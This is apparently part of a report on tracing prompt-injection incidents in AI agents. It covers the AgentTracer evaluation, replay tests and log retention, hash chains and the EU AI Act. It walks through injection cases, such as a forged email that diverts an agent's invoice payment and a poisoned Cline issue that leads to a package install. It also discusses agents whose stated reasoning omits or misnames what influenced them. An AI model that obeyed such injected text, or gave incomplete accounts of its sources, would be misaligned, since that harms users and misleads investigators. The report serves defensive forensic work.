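The ordinary calls added less difficulty than their number suggests, because the investigator supplies the suspicious action and cutting the log then removes most of the unrelated activity. On another 100 attacks, the researchers instead had a model analyse the complete history. Its accuracy in identifying the entry point fell only from 91% to 89%, but the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens.

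Because every log contained an attack, the results don't show how often AgentTracer would mistake an ordinary error for an injection. A test on 100 logs without attacks covered only the comparison with the user's authorisation. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links, or 3.5%. Another 25 links did depart from the user's request, but no attacker was involved. Yao and colleagues did not trace these back, so the test doesn't show how many would have led to an external source and counted as injections.

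They also compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on 100 attacks. The table includes four of the alternatives: three existing methods and Codex reading the log directly.

| Method | Correct entry point | Malicious calls found | Reported calls that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
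| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |

AgentTracer's lead in identifying the entry point ranged from 18 to 54 percentage points. AgentArmor found more of the malicious calls, but nearly half of the calls it reported were legitimate. The researchers wrote their own versions of methods that lacked a complete public implementation, working from the published descriptions, and these versions may have performed worse than the originals.

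### When the log or the reasoning misleads

AgentTracer needs the agent's reasoning because malicious calls may share no data. The call that clears working memory takes no arguments, so it contains no reference to the access key. When the researchers linked each call to the next one chronologically instead of using the reasoning, entry-point accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of malicious calls found fell from 90% to 59%.

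Yao and colleagues treat this as an indication of how AgentTracer would perform on an agent that records no reasoning. The indication is rough because an investigator could still match values between calls or replay decisions. Entry-point accuracy fell further, to 64%, when a model judged each link directly instead of using the structured comparison.

False reasoning, which the researchers didn't test, may be worse than missing reasoning. AgentTracer checks that the agent made the call described in its reasoning, but not that the source named there caused the call. Suppose the fraudulent email told the agent to describe 999 as the account on the invoice. The path would then lead to the invoice instead of the email. An investigator could catch this by opening the invoice, which lists account 111. But if the agent leaves an influence out, its reasoning may contain no false statement.

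More structured records have the same weakness. In *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), the agent must state where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The researchers don't fully trust these statements. An investigator can search the named source for a value the agent says it copied, but a value it says it derived is harder to check.

AgentTracer also assumes that the attacker can't alter the log. Even an intact log can mislead if it stores a link to a source instead of the text, because the source can change after the agent reads it. An investigator who followed a link to the Cline issue ten minutes after it was posted would have found the title "user error".

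Cutting the log can remove the entry point too. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize emails about Acme and later, in the same conversation, to pay the invoice. The agent read E for the summary, and E is still in its context when it makes the payment, but AgentTracer keeps only the part of the log from the payment request onward.

Finally, the graph covers only tool calls. In the Cline attack, Claude only had to install a package, and code in the package could carry out the remaining steps. AgentTracer's path would end at the installation. To follow the attack further, an investigator would need records of the files and network connections that the code used. Yao and colleagues suggest linking such records to the tool call that started the code.

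### Tracing forward and across sessions

Tracing back from the payment finds only what led to it. Suppose the agent in the copying variant also saved "Acme: 999" to the company's supplier list after paying. The backward trace would miss this action, and the next payment to Acme may also go to 999.

Once the investigator has identified E, the search therefore has to run forward:

1. Find every run, by any agent, that read E or a copy of it.
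2. List everything the agent wrote, sent or changed in those runs after reading it.
3. Find every later run that read any of those items, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

If the records are complete, this list includes every recorded effect of the injection, but it also includes unrelated actions, because much of what an agent does after reading an email has nothing to do with it. The investigator can narrow the list by replaying doubtful actions. For passwords and tokens, it is safer to work from the full list and replace everything the attacker could have read. For Cline, this meant replacing the tokens for three publishing services. The search won't find actions the agent failed to take, so the investigator should also compare the tasks users requested with those the agent completed.

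An injection saved to memory can affect the agent's actions months later. Suppose the agent saved Acme's supposed new account in March and used it for another invoice in June, after someone had deleted E. The June log leads back only to the memory entry. Yao and colleagues propose finding the call that created or changed the entry, building a graph of that earlier session and joining it to the later session's graph at the entry. They tried this on 45 attacks and found the correct entry point in more than 85%, but left the result out of their main evaluation because the sample was too small and covered too few situations.

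This works only if the log shows the entry being both written and read. Some software adds memory entries to the prompt without a tool call. An agent may also merge several notes into one entry, which then has several possible origins. Replays also need two stages. Removing the entry from the June context tests whether it changed the payment, and removing E from the March context tests whether the agent would have saved the entry anyway.

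### Investigating the duplicate variant

In the duplicate variant, two emails give 999 as Acme's new account. Suppose the log is complete and the agent's reasoning mentions only E1.

The candidate sources in the execution graph are the request, the invoice and both emails. A text search finds the account number, 999, in both emails, while AgentTracer would identify only E1 because it relies on the agent's reasoning. So far, the evidence shows that both emails reached the model before the payment and contained the account number, but not that either had an effect.

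Replays test the effect. These results are invented, with 100 runs for each context:

| Context | Payments to 999 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95 |
| Without E1 | 94 |
| Without E2 | 94 |
| Without either email | 0 |

Removing either email alone changes almost nothing, so the next step is to look for a second sufficient source, and the text search has already turned up E2 as a candidate. Removing both emails stops the payments to 999. The runs with one email missing show that either email was enough when combined with the request and the invoice.

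The agent made no payments in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With only 20 runs, the limit would be about 14%. If the agent had still paid 999 in 40 of the 100 runs without either email, the investigator would need to look for a third source. Replays can't reveal copies that the agent never opened, so someone should also search the rest of the mailbox.

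The next step is to check whether the agent was permitted to use that source. The user's request allowed it to take the account number only from the invoice, so the investigator can now report that the agent took the number from a source it was not permitted to use.

The investigator also needs facts from outside the log to call the incident an injection. Acme can confirm whether it changed its account, if the investigator contacts it using details from before the incident. If Acme did change the account, the agent relied on the wrong source, but nobody attacked the agent. If it didn't, the notices were false, but one of the senders may have been an Acme employee who forwarded a forgery in good faith.

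If Acme confirms that the notices were false and the senders turn out to be outsiders, investigators can conclude that two injected emails diverted the payment, that either alone would have been enough, and that removing both would very probably have prevented the diversion. They shouldn't state which email the agent copied the number from, because the only evidence for E1 is the agent's own reasoning. They also shouldn't attribute both emails to one attacker without evidence from the mail servers.

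## Records that must exist before an incident

The replays in the duplicate variant depended on a complete log. The investigator had the request, the invoice and both emails as the model had read them, and could run the same model on them again. If the company had saved only "transfer, 4,200, account 999, success", no attribution method could have recovered the rest. Companies have to decide what to save before they know which run they will need to investigate.

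### What to save

| Record | Question it answers | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context of each model call, after any cutting or summarising | What did the model read before it acted? | The ability to rule sources out and to replay the decision |
| The identity of each source and when the agent retrieved it | Who supplied the text, and through which tool call? | The entry point of an injection |
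| A copy of each source, or at least a hash (a short fingerprint of its content) | Is the document there now the one the agent read? | Proof that someone later changed it |
| The model version, standing instructions and tool descriptions | Which system made the decision? | Assurance that a replay tests the same system |
| The sampling settings and any random seed | How much does the action vary by chance? | A fair comparison between replays and the original run |
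| Tool calls, results and errors | What did the agent do, and did it work? | The extent of the damage |
| Memory writes and reads | Did the text survive into later sessions? | The link from a later payment to the original email |
| Human approvals, with what the person saw | Did anyone agree to this account? | The difference between approving a payment and approving account 999 |

The model's context can differ from the documents the agent opened. If an invoice is 40 pages long and the software passes only the first ten to the model, a saved copy of the invoice includes 30 pages the model didn't receive.

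The investigator also needs a record of any model call that wrote a summary, including the call's full input. If the software had replaced the email with a summary containing the sentence "Acme's account is 999", the investigator could replay that call without the email, as with a memory entry, to test whether the sentence would still have appeared.

Approvals are easy to record badly. If a clerk's screen showed "Pay Acme 4,200" without the account number, a click on "approve" isn't evidence that the clerk agreed to pay account 999. When Zhang's runtime releases sensitive data to an outside recipient, it ties the human approval to one recipient, one payload and specific versions of the sources, and the approval works only once.

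*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs usually cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures in work shared by people and AI systems come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. A record of what the approver saw would help reveal some of these failures.

### Links and hashes

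Many logs store a link to a source instead of its text, which is a problem if the text changes, as the title of the Cline issue did. Internal documents change too, usually for innocent reasons. If Acme's supplier record now lists account 111, an investigator can't assume that it listed the same account on the day of the payment.

A hash solves part of this problem. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. An investigator who recovers a copy of the email from a backup can therefore check that it is exactly what the agent read by comparing its hash with the recorded one. But nobody can reconstruct an email from its hash, so if every copy is gone, the investigator can't read the email or replay the decision.

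The software should hash the text that the model received. A tool that fetches a web page often removes the formatting before passing it to the model, and a page that displays today's date will have a different hash tomorrow. Saving the original file as well would let an investigator check whether the tool dropped or altered something important.

### Keeping a replay possible

A replay requires the original model as well as the saved context. A company that uses a model through a provider's service usually can't keep a copy, and the provider may retire the model or change the version behind the same name. The log should therefore record the most specific version identifier available, and the company should run its replays soon after an incident.

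If only a newer version of the model is available, the investigator should first run it on the unaltered context. If it pays account 111 every time, removing the email can't show why the old version paid 999. If it usually pays 999 but stops when the email is removed, the email influences the new version, which is only weak evidence that it influenced the old one. The investigator can still establish what was in the old version's context, where the account number appeared and whether the user had permitted that source.

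The records should also include the exact settings, although Suzuki's tests showed that reusing the same settings doesn't guarantee identical output. For a simulated environment, the saved state should include the position of any random number generator.

Replays should use recorded tool results and must not reach the real bank. Zhang addresses a related danger, a crash after the runtime has sent a request but before it receives the result. In Zhang's design, the runtime saves the intended action before sending anything. If it restarts without a confirmed result, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically repeat the call. In the invoice case, this would leave a record of the attempted transfer even if the program crashed during the payment, and would avoid paying twice.

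### Hash chains, signatures and attestations

An investigator also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, describe a hash chain for an agent's context. After each step, the system computes

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r),$$

where $H_n$ is the previous hash, $\sigma$ is a digital signature on the request that authorised the step, $r$ is the result, and $\|$ means joining the pieces together. To create a signature, the signer needs a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

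In the copying variant, $H_1$ could cover the opening of the invoice, $H_2$ the mailbox search that returned the fraudulent email, and $H_3$ the transfer. If someone later edits the stored email to say 111, recomputing the chain gives an $H_2$, and therefore an $H_3$, that differs from the saved value.

The saved hashes can reveal the edit only if the person who edited the email couldn't also replace them. The signatures make it hard to invent a request, but in the published formula they don't cover the result. An administrator could leave the signed mailbox search alone, replace the email it returned and recompute every later hash. Deleting the last few steps would also leave a shorter chain that passes the check.

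The remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor. If the auditor holds the original $H_3$, the administrator can't substitute a different history leading up to it. Rajagopalan and Rao write that a chain verifies if and only if nobody has tampered with it, but this holds only if the verifier has a trustworthy copy of the final hash. Steps taken since the auditor last received a hash remain unprotected.

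Rajagopalan and Rao also sign each prompt. A prompt that an agent derives from an earlier one carries the earlier prompt's signature and the text of the user's original request, which helps an investigator follow instructions through several agents. But if the fraudulent email leads an agent to write "pay account 999" for another agent, the first agent signs that prompt, and its recorded ancestry leads back to the user because the email was part of the context and not a parent prompt. It would be wrong to infer from the genuine signature that the user chose the account.

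An attestation is a signed statement about how something happened. It might certify that a particular version of the logging software was running, or that an agent completed a required approval step. Its value depends on who signed it and what they could check. A bank can attest that it received a transfer order for account 999, but not that an email caused the agent to send it.

None of these techniques proves that a log was complete or true when the software wrote it. If an agent read the email through a shell command that the software didn't log, the email will be missing from the log, but the hash chain can still be intact. The chain also preserves any false reason the agent gave for the payment. Zhang also warns that a complete set of records doesn't prove that an outside service behaved honestly, and that an administrator with access to the runtime's database can alter its records.

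In their survey of execution traces, Wang and colleagues found that published research on agents rarely reports logs with tamper evidence or attestations. They reviewed 71 works, found by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently coded the results. A system might also have protections against tampering that its paper doesn't mention. The finding is good evidence of a gap in the research but weak evidence about companies' private logs.

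### Logging standards

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request passes through a software system, is one of the survey's starting points. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, its settings and the number of tokens, which makes logs from different products easier to combine. But recording the text of prompts and responses has been optional, so a company could follow the conventions and have a log that shows a mailbox search but not the text of the emails it returned.

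The W3C PROV vocabulary can describe how such records relate, but it doesn't require anyone to keep them. Wang and colleagues list a unified format for agent traces as an open problem. Technical standards for the European Union's AI Act are late, and the EU gave that delay as one reason for amending the Act in 2026.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and some systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work.

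| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
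| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) set the later dates when it amended the Act in July. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, the Act therefore doesn't yet require anyone to keep an agent's logs.

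The amendment did not postpone the duty to report incidents under Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists that duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far Article 73 binds providers before December 2027.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires little detail in logs. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must provide "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. They must record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by providers and deployers. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified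 the result. It doesn't mention saving a language model's context, and it doesn't require tamper-evident logs.

Both six-month periods are minimums, and other laws can change them. Article 19, as reproduced on the law firm site activeMind.legal, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both include an exception for data-protection law. Financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

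The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the deadlines for reporting. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

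This causal test concerns whether the AI system led to the harm, so the provider doesn't have to identify which source in the context led the system to act. In the invoice case, the transfer log would be enough to connect the agent with the payment, whether the account number came from the email or the invoice. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk anyway, and a loss of 4,200 is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

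After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It will often need to find the source to do this well, but Article 73 doesn't prescribe replays or any other method. To protect the evidence, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It can probably test a copy of the system with the email removed without giving this notice, but may need to give it before editing the live agent's memory.

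The European Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template the following month (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Two other provisions in the amended Act could help investigators. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises that company and can order it to retain data needed to check compliance, but such an order can't recover logs already deleted. When the companies are different, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could include notice before the supplier retires a model, although the article doesn't specify this.

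### Privacy, secrecy and storage

An agent's full context can include salaries, medical details, passwords and confidential contracts. Saving all of it creates a second copy of this sensitive material, often with different access rules from the original. If an attacker has planted instructions in the context, the log preserves those too, and a language model that an investigator uses to analyse the log may follow them.

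An agent's prompts can be stored compactly because each one mostly repeats the previous one. If a run has 200 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving every prompt in full takes about 20 million tokens. Saving each addition once, with a list of which items each call used, takes about 200,000. The list must also record any cuts or summaries, or the investigator will reconstruct the wrong context.

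Saving hashes instead of text protects long, unpredictable documents reasonably well, but not short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this if the company stores the key separately from the log. Hashes also let a company delete text without breaking a hash chain, if it built the chain from the items' hashes rather than their full text.

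A company could keep full copies of emails and web pages from outsiders, since these are the most likely to contain an injection and the company can't rely on finding them later. For internal documents, a hash and a version number may be enough if the document system reliably keeps old versions. Keeping full copies of only the outside material reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because outsiders' emails also contain personal data.

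Deleting logs early limits the damage from a leak, but investigators often start late. In the Cline attack, 20 days passed between the malicious issue and the altered release. A company that deleted its logs after two weeks would have lost the record of the agent's run before the release appeared. An agent's memory can make this delay much longer. If an agent saves an account number and first uses it eight months later, investigators with only six months of logs can't tell where the number came from. The record of a memory write should therefore last at least as long as the memory entry and anything derived from it, subject to data-protection law.

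A company can retain full records but limit who can read them. Most staff who maintain an agent need only timings, errors and tool names. The company can encrypt the full text separately, require a second person's approval to open it and log each time someone opens it. When the company suspects an incident, it should suspend automatic deletion for the affected runs and for any later runs that used their output.
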